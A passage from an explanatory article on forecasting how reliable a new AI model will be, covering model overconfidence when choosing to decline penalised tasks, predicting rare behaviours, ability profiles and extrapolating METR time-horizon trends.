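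The researchers then let models decline tasks when failure was penalised. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. For example, if success earns £1 and failure costs £3, it is worth accepting any task with more than a 75% chance of success. A model that estimates its chance at 90% will accept, expecting to gain 60p on average. If its real chance is 60%, it will lose 60p on average. After seeing their own failures in the prompt, some models became less overconfident and made much better choices, but others did not.

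### Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet

Barkan, Black and Sourbut's method can be used only once a model exists to answer the questions. Any correction for overconfidence would also have to be measured again for each new model, which could be overconfident by a different amount.

Rare behaviours are almost as hard to forecast. The method uses results from a few requests to predict how the same model will behave over many. A developer could apply it to an unfinished version of a model, but post-training aims to change the very probabilities that the forecast relies on, so the forecast would be useful only if someone had checked on earlier models how much post-training changes them.

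With ability profiles, the ratings of the questions don't depend on the model, so you only need to forecast the new model's abilities. You could profile several generations on the same questions and extrapolate the trend in each ability separately. This would allow for a model that improves quickly at mathematics and slowly at spatial reasoning, but it assumes that developers will keep working on the same things. It also doesn't work for a skill that no earlier model has shown, as OpenAI found with the hardest problems in its GPT-4 forecast.

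People use time horizons for forecasts because the horizons follow a trend. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months. Extending this trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 gives a 50% horizon of about 68 hours in December. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval gives 28 and 370 hours. Fitting the trend to many models would narrow this range. To forecast reliability from the horizon, you would also need to know how steeply the new model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and how its performance on METR's tasks relates to its performance on the work you want done.

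Predicting how often a model will give a wrong answer instead of declining requires information that outsiders usually don't have about the developer, such as whether the developer's training rewards guessing.

Developers are in a better position because they can train a series of small models the same way as the planned large one, as they do to fit scaling laws. They could measure the small models' abilities, rarest behaviours and overconfidence, then see whether each measurement changes smoothly enough with size to predict its value for the next model in the series.
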